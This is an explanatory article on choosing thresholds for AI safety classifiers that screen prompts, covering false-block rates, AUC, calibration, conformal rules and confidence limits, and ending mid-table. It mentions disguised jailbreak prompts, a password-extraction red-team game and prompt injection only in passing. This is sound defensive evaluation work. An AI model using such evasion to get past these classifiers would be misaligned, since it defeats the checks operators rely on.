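# Setting the thresholds of AI safety classifiers so that benign requests are rarely blocked, and what AUC and a zero false-block rate show

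## Scores, thresholds, false blocks and AUC

A safety classifier is a program that screens the prompts people send to a language model. It gives each prompt a score, which is higher the more likely the prompt is to be harmful, and the company running the model sets a threshold for acting on the score. In the simplest arrangement, the system blocks every prompt whose score reaches the threshold and passes the rest to the model. Developers add this layer because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for Google DeepMind's work on classifiers that catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

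A classifier can err by blocking a benign prompt or by letting a harmful one through. The false-block rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of benign prompts that the system blocks. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but can't reduce either, so choosing a threshold means trading one kind of error against the other.

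Because most traffic is benign, even a low false-block rate can produce many false blocks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from email, and the same arithmetic applies to prompts. A security team receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. This share of harmful items is called the base rate. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 450 phishing emails and also flags about 500 legitimate ones, so more than half of the flagged emails are harmless. The filter's flag rate, the share of all traffic it flags, is about 1.9%. A company can calculate the flag rate from its logs, but to measure the false-block rate, someone has to establish which items were benign.

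Benign prompts also differ in how easily a classifier mistakes them for harmful ones, so a false-block rate depends on which prompts it is measured on. A classifier seldom blocks a request for a cake recipe. It is more likely to block hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a particular software flaw.

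### Where the score comes from

Many classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to judge whether a text is safe. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early one, uses a written list of harm categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) lists WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among its many successors.

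Since a guard model answers with a word, the score has to come from the probabilities behind the word. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the first word the model produces: if the word is "unsafe", that probability is the score, and if it is "safe", the score is one minus the probability. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the model's raw output values for both words and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

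score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Here u is the raw value for "unsafe" and s is the raw value for "safe". The score is 0.5 when the two are equal and about 0.75 when u is 1.1 higher than s.

A prompted model is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a classifier. Kramár and colleagues add the user's text to a fixed detection prompt and send both to a Gemini model, which answers yes or no and gives no score to set a threshold on. One can ask for a score instead, but the scores tend to be coarse. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o how likely emails were to be phishing, Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, and neither used any between 0.3 and 0.7. BERT, a much smaller language model that they had fine-tuned for the task, produced 1,176. With only 10 or 11 values, moving the threshold either changes nothing or changes the decision on a large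 block of emails at once.

Guard models can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost nowhere to set a threshold. It kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were held to 1%.

The activation probe is the type of classifier that needs the least compute. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes many numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the sums over the prompt. A standard function then converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra compute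 is for the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues put this at less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that their language-model classifiers need. This difference is the main reason for using two thresholds.

### Fifteen prompts and two thresholds

Suppose a classifier scores ten benign prompts at 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.46 and 0.72, and five harmful ones at 0.38, 0.64, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97. With a single threshold at 0.75, the system blocks none of the benign prompts (a false-block rate of zero) and three of the five harmful ones (a detection rate of 60%). Zero false blocks in only ten benign prompts is weak evidence about the false-block rate in general.

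The two harmful prompts at 0.38 and 0.64 get through. To catch them with the same threshold, the operator would have to lower it to 0.38 and would then also block the benign prompts at 0.46 and 0.72. The alternative is to keep 0.75 as a high threshold, at or above which the system blocks, and to add a low threshold, below which it allows a prompt without further checks. Prompts scoring between the two fall in the escalation band, where a second and usually costlier check decides. With the low threshold at 0.35 the fifteen prompts divide like this:

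| Score | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 8 | 0 | Allow |
| From 0.35 up to 0.75 | 2 | 2 | Second check |
| 0.75 and above | 0 | 3 | Block |

Kramár and colleagues use the same rule, with a probe giving the score and a prompted Gemini model as the second check. Gemini, which is expensive to run, then checks only the prompts whose probe scores are inconclusive, four out of fifteen in the example.

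The outcome for those four depends on the second check. If it judges all four correctly, the system catches every harmful prompt and still blocks no benign one. If it blocks all four, the false-block rate rises from zero to 20%. The false-block rate for the high threshold alone therefore omits any false blocks the second check adds. The risk with the low threshold is that a harmful prompt scoring below it gets no second check. In the example, the lowest harmful score is 0.38, only just above the low threshold.

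### The ROC curve and the area under it

Every position of a single blocking threshold gives one false-block rate and one detection rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, call this pair the operating point. Moving the threshold down through the fifteen scores produces a series of them:

| Threshold | False-block rate | Detection rate |
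|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 100% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-block rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The AUC, or AUROC, is the area under this curve. In this example the curve is a staircase, so the area is the sum of three rectangles (width × height), which is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94.

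There is a second way to reach this number that says more about its meaning. Pair each harmful prompt with each benign one, which makes 50 pairs, and count how often the harmful prompt has the higher score. The harmful prompt at 0.38 outscores eight of the ten benign prompts, the one at 0.64 outscores nine, and the other three outscore all ten. That makes 47 of 50, again 0.94. In general:

AUC = (pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

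In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982), Hanley and McNeil explained to radiologists that the AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with a disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. They also pointed out that the Wilcoxon statistic, which compares two groups by rank, estimates the same probability. The AUC is 1 if a classifier scores every harmful prompt above every benign one, and averages 0.5 if it assigns scores at random.

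The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold. If all fifteen scores rose by 0.05, the AUC would stay at 0.94, but the benign prompt at 0.72 would rise to 0.77 and be blocked at the 0.75 threshold.

### Training, calibration and test prompts

Developers need three separate sets of labelled prompts. They fit the classifier on a training set, choose the threshold on a calibration set (often called a validation set) and report results on a test set.

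The calibration set excludes training prompts because the classifier has already learned from their labels. Training lowers the scores of benign training prompts and raises those of harmful ones, often by more than it does for prompts the classifier has never seen. An operator who used training prompts to set the threshold would therefore set it too low and block more benign users than intended.

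The threshold also has to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Suppose the fifteen prompts above are the calibration set, and the operator picked 0.75 because the highest benign score was 0.72. The zero false-block rate is then guaranteed, because any set of benign prompts has a zero rate when the threshold is above its highest score. If the operator had set the threshold just above 0.72, an eleventh benign prompt from the same source would have about a one in eleven chance of being blocked, because each of the eleven prompts is equally likely to have the highest score.

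Bista and colleagues used their validation emails to choose a threshold meant to hold false positives to 1%. With scores from Claude, that threshold flagged 4.0% of the legitimate emails in the test set. A threshold derived from 2,000 further emails, all known to be legitimate, flagged only 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With BERT, which gives finer scores, the two methods flagged 0.8% and 0.6%, so they attribute most of Claude's gap to its coarse scores. Without a test set, they would not have discovered the 4.0% rate before deployment. Their procedure is to train, validate and freeze the classifier, calibrate on separate data, and only then deploy. Whenever the classifier changes, a new calibration set has to be collected and scored.

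Their calibration set contained no phishing. A threshold that only has to meet a target false-block rate can be set with benign examples alone, and Shire and Kim also set theirs this way. Kramár and colleagues used both benign and harmful examples because they wanted the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of false blocks and misses, with false blocks of ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

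Test data can also leak into choices other than the threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation prompts. Another version would often have done much better on the test prompts, but choosing it would have made the published error rate misleadingly low.

The researchers kept the training, validation and test prompts separate and also drew them from different sources. The ordinary traffic used in training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic used in validation and testing came from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding, while all of the test prompts did. A difference like this between the prompts a classifier is trained on and those it is later used on is called a distribution shift. A test that includes one is harsher, and probably closer to deployment, than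 a test on more prompts of the same kind.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In the term "calibration set", "calibration" means finding the threshold that gives a target error rate, such as blocking 1% of benign prompts. In much of the literature on guard models, the word instead means making the scores accurate as probabilities, so that 80% of the prompts that score 0.8 are harmful.

The base rate is one reason a classifier's scores can rank prompts well but be wrong as probabilities. A third of the fifteen prompts are harmful. Suppose the same classifier ran on traffic in which one prompt in a thousand is harmful, with benign and harmful prompts scoring as before. The false-block rate and the AUC would not change, since neither depends on the mix. But only about one in 500 prompts in the escalation band, with scores from 0.38 to 0.72, would be harmful, so those scores would be badly wrong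 as probabilities.

The usual measure of such error is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and the share of its predictions that were right, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. We can do a similar calculation for the fifteen prompts by using the three rows of the first table as bins and treating the score as a probability of harm. The average scores are 0.12, 0.55 and 0.89, the true shares of harmful prompts are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the weighted average gap is 0.10. If every score and both thresholds are halved, each prompt is handled as before and the AUC is still 0.94, but the error doubles to 0.20.

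Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on twelve public datasets. On ordinary prompts the best of them, WildGuard, averaged 14.4%, and an ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. On prompts that attackers had disguised to slip past safeguards, WildGuard had the best F1 score of the models tested, 92.8%, but an ECE of 34.9%. (F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful.) So its cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" worked well for these prompts even though its probabilities were far off. F1 does not give the false-block rate, so this result doesn't show how many benign prompts that cut-off would block.

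It is also unclear whether the probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. Liu and colleagues describe guard models as generally overconfident. But an F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86% of the decisions were right, whatever the mix of prompts. If both figures describe the same predictions, overconfidence can account for at most about 13 of the 34.9 points, and most of the error must come from underconfidence.

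Lek and colleagues found a milder mismatch of the same kind between ranking and calibration. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful texts above benign ones slightly better than their own model, LLaDA-Guard, but it was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.138 compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the raw values behind the score by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above one pulls every score towards 0.5 but keeps their order. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels. Liu and colleagues got a much smaller improvement with WildGuard, whose average calibration error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%. The most likely explanation is that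 Hu fitted each temperature on half of a pool of items and measured the error on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. The models also differed, so the comparison is loose.

Changing the temperature leaves the labels the same when the threshold is 0.5, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Any other threshold has to be adjusted along with the scores. With a temperature of 2, the score of the harmful prompt in the example drops from 0.81 to 0.67, so a threshold left at 0.75 would let the prompt through. The equivalent threshold is 0.63.

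## What a finite set of benign prompts can show about the false-block rate

In the fifteen-prompt example, a threshold of 0.75 blocked none of the ten benign prompts. A classifier that blocks 20% of benign traffic would still block none of ten benign prompts about 11% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out a false-block rate as high as 20%.

### The limit after zero false blocks

Suppose an operator fixes a threshold and then tests it on n benign prompts, drawn independently from the traffic the classifier will meet. If the true false-block rate is p, each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

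(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier blocks none of ten benign prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true false-block rate is 26%. If the true rate were higher, a test of ten prompts would produce at least one false block more than 95% of the time.

If none of n benign prompts is blocked, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-block rate p at about 3/n. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

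| Benign prompts tested, none blocked | 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

An operator therefore needs at least 299 benign prompts without a single block to claim a false-block rate below 1%, and at least 2,995 to claim a rate below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a large service, because with a million benign prompts a day it means 1,000 false blocks a day.

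The 95% means that if many operators tested their classifiers and calculated limits this way, at most 5% of them would get a limit below their true rate. A Bayesian who starts by treating every rate as equally likely would replace n with n + 1 and get nearly the same limit, but could also say that a particular classifier's true rate has a 95% chance of being below it.

### Exact intervals, and an example of good reporting

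The same reasoning works when the test turns up some false blocks. The limit is then the rate at which a test would produce that many blocks or fewer only 5% of the time. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use this limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. One false block raises the number of prompts needed to support a 1% limit from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. The operator has to choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the limit looks good enough gives more than one chance to get a low limit by luck.

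Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) show in *Gandalf the Red* how to report a false-block rate of zero with a confidence interval. They studied a game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password, with a different defence at each level. To see how the defences affect ordinary users, they also sent the model 1,000 general chatbot prompts and 60 borderline ones, which they wrote to look suspicious (such as a request for good ways to protect a password). With the weakest defence, a single sentence telling the model not to give the password away, GPT-4o-mini wrongly refused none of the prompts in either set. The reported rate is 0.0% for both sets, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.37% for the general prompts and 0 to 6.06% for the borderline ones.

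These upper limits are a little higher than the rule of three gives, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. With zero refusals in n prompts, its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The 6.06% corresponds to 59 prompts rather than 60, most likely because the researchers left out prompts that the model refused even without a defence. The model itself does the refusing here, without a classifier or threshold, but the arithmetic is the same.

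GPT-4 with the same defence refused one of the borderline prompts (1.8%), but the interval runs from 0.04% to 9.39%, so this result is no basis for preferring GPT-4o-mini. A set of about 60 prompts is far too small to establish that a false-block rate is low, though it can establish that a rate is high. When Pfister and colleagues combined all their defences, GPT-4o-mini's rate on the borderline prompts rose to 32.2%, with an interval of 20.6% to 45.6%.

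An interval of this kind accounts only for random variation in which prompts were sampled, not for errors in detecting refusals. Pfister and colleagues identified refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they would have counted a refusal worded differently as a pass, however many prompts they used.

### When zero is automatic

The calculation does not apply if the threshold was set just above the highest benign score in the same set, because that guarantees zero false blocks on the set. The true false-block rate then depends on how much other benign traffic scores above the threshold.

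For any benign prompt, consider the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. If no two scores are tied, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a randomly drawn prompt. The highest-scoring of n prompts has the smallest of the n shares, and that smallest share is the false-block rate of a threshold placed just above it. The rate exceeds a value x only if all n shares do:

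P(true rate > x) = (1 − x)^n

This is the Beta(1, n) distribution, which has a mean of 1/(n + 1). With ten prompts, the mean is 9.1%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 26%.

The 26% limit is the same as before, but here it comes only from the number of prompts, and the observed zero adds no information. A program that gave every prompt a random score would also block none of the ten, and its true rate would follow the same distribution. It would be useless as a classifier, since it would block harmful prompts no more often than benign ones.

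### The conformal rule

Few operators need a threshold above every benign score. Most would accept a small false-block rate, such as 1%, in exchange for catching more harmful prompts. Conformal prediction, a family of methods based on ranks, gives a rule for placing the threshold:

1. Choose a target false-block rate, α, and freeze the classifier.
2. Score n benign calibration prompts and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
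3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get a rank, k.
4. Place the threshold just above the k-th score, so that the system blocks anything higher.

With 100 prompts and a target of 5%, the rank is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, rounded up to 96, and four calibration scores lie above the threshold. A new benign prompt is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The system blocks it only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. Leaving five calibration scores (5%) above the threshold instead of four would raise this probability to 5.9%.

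For a 1% target, the conformal rule needs at least 99 prompts. With fewer, the rank is higher than the number of prompts, n, and the rule blocks nothing. With exactly 99, the rule puts the threshold just above the highest score, which automatically gives zero false blocks on those prompts. Setting the threshold this way for any n is therefore a special case of the conformal rule, with a target of 1/(n + 1).

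### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one threshold

The 4.95% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and the threshold it gives may have a false-block rate above or below that average. With 100 prompts and a 5% target, the true false-block rate is between about 2% and 9% for nine out of ten calibration sets, and it exceeds the target for 44% of all sets.

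In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an activation probe on 100 benign prompts, aiming for a 5% false-block rate, and then tested it on 200 other benign prompts. Across four layers of a Llama model and three training runs, the measured rates ranged from 4.0% to 9.0%. That range is about what we would expect from chance with 100 calibration prompts, and testing on only 200 prompts adds some noise. All twelve measurements used the same calibration and test prompts, so they are not independent checks of the method.

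An operator who wants assurance about a single threshold can use a stricter method, which keeps the true rate below the target for at least 95% of calibration sets. Statisticians study this problem as Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. Like the conformal rule, the method uses ranks, but it leaves fewer calibration scores above the threshold. The permitted number is the largest j such that, if the true rate were exactly the target α, n prompts would produce j or fewer false blocks at most 5% of the time. For 100 prompts and a 5% target, j is one, while the conformal rule leaves four scores above the threshold.

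The table compares the two rules for a target of 1%.

| Calibration prompts | Scores left above the threshold, conformal rule | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, conformal rule | Scores left above the threshold, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% | Not possible |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 46% | 4 |
| 2,000 | 19 | 47% | 12 |

Using more prompts reduces the amount by which the conformal rule exceeds its target, but not the chance that it does. With 2,000 prompts the true rate is seldom above 1.4%, whereas with 100 it has a 13% chance of being above 2%. The stricter rule needs at least 299 prompts for a 1% target, the same number as in the rule of three. It also detects somewhat fewer harmful requests, because its threshold is higher. The conformal average may be good enough for a company that recalibrates often and cares about the total number of false blocks over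 a year, but a company that will keep one threshold for a long time has more reason to use the stricter rule.

Both guarantees assume that future benign prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that a new benign prompt could just as well have been one of the calibration prompts. If the two kinds of prompt differ, the conformal bound rises from α to α + ε, according to Bista and colleagues, where ε is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. With a target α of 1% and an ε of 2%, the bound is 3%.

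Ordinary data collection can introduce such a difference. A company can calibrate only on emails confirmed as legitimate, and as Bista and colleagues point out, these are not a random sample. Some were cleared automatically, some were sent to an analyst and some were confirmed by a customer, and each route over-represents certain kinds of email.

### The conformal rule on phishing emails

Bista and colleagues' system, ConformalGuard, applies the conformal rule to email filters. They used the rule to derive thresholds from 2,000 legitimate emails, and these thresholds kept both BERT and Claude under a 1% target. The test set held 3,911 other legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails, all from public collections.

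With GPT-4o's scores, the filter flagged only 0.1% of the legitimate test emails, but it caught only 56.4% of the unwanted ones. GPT-4o gave just ten distinct scores, so many emails were tied, and the conformal rule can't place a threshold inside a group of tied scores. Any target from 0.1% to 1% therefore gave the same threshold. The next threshold down caught 88.7% of the unwanted emails but flagged 1.5% of the legitimate ones, so the rule excluded it. Bista and colleagues would not use GPT-4o's scores for a 1% target.

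They tried two remedies. The first was to run GPT-4o three times with some randomness and average the scores. Compared with a single random run, this raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false positives at about 0.5% in both cases. Averaging also triples the number of calls to the model. The second was to break ties at random, which raised detection to 80.0% with an average false positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, so the filter could flag an email once and clear an identical one the next time.

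The paper's most practical result is that the conformal threshold sends fewer legitimate emails to review. If 2% of incoming emails are phishing, BERT with a threshold chosen on validation data sends 83 legitimate emails to review for every 10,000 received, compared with 58 with the conformal threshold. The difference is 25 emails (95% interval 10 to 43), and detection hardly changes (99.5% compared with 99.6%).

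This gain is weak evidence for the conformal rule, because BERT's original threshold already met the 1% target. The rule happened to choose a slightly higher threshold, which produced about ten fewer false positives in the test set (23 instead of 33). The researchers say that the rule doesn't make a classifier better at telling emails apart, and that someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same threshold directly. The rule's advantage is that it doesn't need those labels. The Claude result is stronger evidence, because the validation threshold there had exceeded the target fourfold.

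Bista and colleagues also repeated the BERT calibration with random subsets of their 2,000 emails. The average false positive rate stayed at 0.6%, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. They report a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000, but this zero is also automatic, because every subset of that size contains the same emails.

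One calibration set can support several thresholds. ConformalGuard gives each email a p-value, which is roughly the share of legitimate calibration emails that scored at least as high. It clears emails with a p-value above 0.10, blocks those at 0.005 or below, and sends the rest to an analyst or a specialist for review. If the assumptions hold, on average at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked. The calibration set contains no phishing emails, so there is no matching guarantee about how many of them the system clears.

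### Choosing among several candidates

Developers often try several classifiers on the same benign prompts and keep the one with the fewest false blocks. That classifier may have been lucky, so the upper limit calculated for a single classifier is too low. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, 5% becomes 0.25%, and the limit after zero false blocks rises from about 3/n to about 6/n, where n is the number of prompts. Supporting a 1% limit then takes 597 prompts instead of 299.

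Jawad and colleagues use this correction for a prompted model that answers only "block" or "allow". The model has no threshold to adjust, so they vary the wording of its instructions. They limit the share of attacks that the classifier misses, then choose the wording that passes the most benign prompts. The same mathematics would limit false blocks if benign and harmful prompts swapped roles.

Their simpler method writes 20 versions of the instructions using training data and tests them all on separate prompts. It accepts a 10% chance of error overall, divided equally into 0.5% for each version. One of their datasets has only 149 attacks for this test. To certify that a version misses less than 10% of attacks, the method can allow it at most five misses, or 3.4%. A single version fixed in advance could have missed nine and still qualified. With GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, none of the 20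 qualified. The method found no acceptable version in four of the twelve settings that tested prompt injection (attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input).

The second method repeatedly rewrites the instructions in response to the test results. Without safeguards, this would invalidate the guarantee, because each new version would be partly fitted to the test prompts. The researchers prevent this by limiting the information the search gets from those prompts. The search receives only an upper limit on the miss rate, often coarsely rounded, and ends when it has used up a fixed allowance. This method found an acceptable version in all twelve settings.

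Jawad and colleagues checked the guarantee by repeating the second method on 50 random splits of one dataset, with a ceiling of 20% on missed attacks. The method certified a version in 49 splits, and all 49 versions stayed under the ceiling on test prompts, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee was only for a 90% success rate, so the method seems conservative. But the 49 successes are not independent evidence, because all the splits came from the same pool of examples.

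Tightening the limit on missed attacks caused more benign prompts to be blocked. On the same dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, a 10% limit on missed attacks led to a false-block rate of 42%, while a 30% limit led to a rate of 14%. A certificate for one kind of error does not limit the other, and the researchers list controlling both together as an unsolved problem.

### Duplicates and templates

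All these limits count each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. If a test set of 1,000 benign prompts contains only 100 distinct prompts, each appearing ten times, zero false blocks supports a limit of 3.0%, not 0.30%. Exact copies are easy to remove, and both Bista and colleagues and Jawad and colleagues removed them. Prompts made by filling in a template are harder to deal with, because they look different but may get similar scores.

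Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that flags an AI agent's reply if it too closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. The benign test set contained 192 replies, eight from each of 24 request templates. Suppose the classifier had flagged none of them. If the replies were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-block rate would be 1.5%. If replies from the same template always got the same decision, the test would have only 24 independent cases and the limit would be 11.7%.

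Most test sets fall somewhere between these extremes. The effective number of independent prompts is commonly approximated as the total number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between decisions within a template. With a correlation of 0.5, the 192 replies provide about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the limit is 6.8%. But a test with no false blocks can't be used to estimate ρ, because all its decisions are the same.

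The extreme case occurred in another of Xiao's experiments, which tested 64 replies from each of three templates. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flagged all 64 replies that quoted an email, all 64 that reused an email as a template and none of the 64 plain acknowledgements, so the 192 replies gave no more information than one from each template would have.

Xiao then raised the threshold, using other replies from the same three templates, and the classifier flagged none of the 192 test replies. Counting the replies gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the false-block rate, while counting the templates gives 63%. The new threshold also missed all 13 harmful replies in that experiment. In the experiment with 24 templates, a threshold that flagged none of the 192 calibration replies later flagged 15 of 192 test replies from one language model and 69 of 192 from another. The test used 24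 new templates and a new email format, so the format change may account for part of the increase.

When a test produces some false blocks, an operator can allow for templates by resampling whole templates instead of single replies. Xiao did this for the threshold of 0.5, which flagged 70 of the 192 test replies (36.5%) from the first model, and got a 95% interval of 21.9% to 51.6%. Treating the replies as independent would have given roughly 30% to 43%, so the 192 replies provided only about as much information as 40 independent ones. Resampling doesn't help when a test produces no false blocks, because every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. The cautious choice is then to use the number of templates, not the number of prompts, in the rule of three.

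## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

A false-block rate describes a classifier at one threshold, while the AUC summarises its performance over all thresholds. For any classifier, the area under the ROC curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. In the fifteen-prompt example, both were 0.94.

### Why the area equals the pairwise probability

Lowering the threshold from above the highest score traces the ROC curve. The curve moves up a step each time the threshold passes a harmful prompt and to the right a step each time it passes a benign one. With ten benign prompts, each step to the right is 0.1 wide. The strip of area under that step is as high as the detection rate at that point, which is the share of harmful prompts that score above the benign prompt just passed. In the example, the strip for the benign prompt at 0.72 is 0.6 high, because three of the five harmful prompts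 score above it.

The area is therefore the share of harmful prompts that outscore a benign prompt, averaged over all the benign prompts, which equals the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one. If a harmful and a benign prompt have the same score, the threshold passes both at once. The curve then moves diagonally and cuts the rectangle for that pair in half, so a tied pair counts as half.

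For a whole population of prompts, the sum becomes an integral:

AUC = ∫ D(f) df, with f running from 0 to 1

D(f) is the detection rate at a false-block rate of f. The AUC is the average of D(f) over all false-block rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Rates up to 1% get only a hundredth of the weight, although an operator who wants to block very few benign prompts may care only about those rates.

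The AUC compares scores in pairs, so it doesn't change if the scores keep their order. Adding 0.05 to all fifteen scores, or halving them, left it at 0.94. An operator therefore can't tell from the AUC where to put the threshold or whether the scores are accurate probabilities.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept the AUC as a measure of how well the scores separate two groups, but they consider the pairwise probability "hardly relevant" to most classification problems, because items seldom arrive in pairs with one known to come from each group. A safety classifier also has to handle each prompt without a known harmful one for comparison.

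### Two classifiers with an AUC of 0.90

Suppose classifier A scores 80% of harmful prompts above every benign prompt but can't distinguish the other 20% from benign traffic at all. Its ROC curve rises vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.8) and then runs straight to (1, 1). Its AUC is 0.90, the sum of a rectangle of area 0.8 and a triangle of area 0.1.

Classifier B scores 80% of benign prompts below every harmful one, but can't distinguish the other 20%, its hard negatives, from harmful prompts. Its ROC curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1) and is flat from there. The area under the curve is a triangle of 0.1 plus a rectangle of 0.8, which is again 0.90.

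| False-block rate | Detection rate, classifier A | Detection rate, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 16.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Classifier A is far better at a high threshold that blocks 1% of benign prompts, but B is better at a low threshold. With B, an operator could allow 80% of benign prompts without further checks and let no harmful prompts through, whereas doing the same with A would let through 16% of harmful prompts. These curves are idealised, but experiments on real safety classifiers have also found gaps between the AUC and detection at a low false-block rate.

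The two curves cross at a false-block rate of 16.7%. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that crossing is likely in practice, because developers usually compare classifiers that perform about equally well. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

A classifier can have an AUC of 0.99 and still catch no harmful prompts at any false-block rate below 1%. This happens if 1% of benign prompts score above every harmful prompt and the rest score below every harmful prompt. The detection rate then stays at zero up to a false-block rate of 1% and jumps to 100% there, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.99. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) notes that measured curves often fall below the diagonal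 near one of their ends. When this happens at the low end, a larger share of benign items than of harmful ones receives the very highest scores.

A high enough AUC does guarantee some detection. If the detection rate at a false-block rate f is d, the curve can be no higher than d to the left of f and no higher than 1 to the right. The AUC is therefore at most f × d + (1 − f), which rearranges to:

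d ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / f

| AUC | Lowest possible detection at 1% false blocks | Lowest possible detection at 0.1% false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% |

The guarantee depends on knowing the AUC to three or four decimal places, which takes a large test set.

### The base rate

Precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, falls as harmful prompts become rarer, even though the AUC, the detection rate and the false-block rate stay the same. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones, and 0.1% of prompts are harmful. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier blocks 950 of them. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so only 8.7% of the 10,940 blocked prompts are harmful.

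With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-block rate:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Base rate | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|
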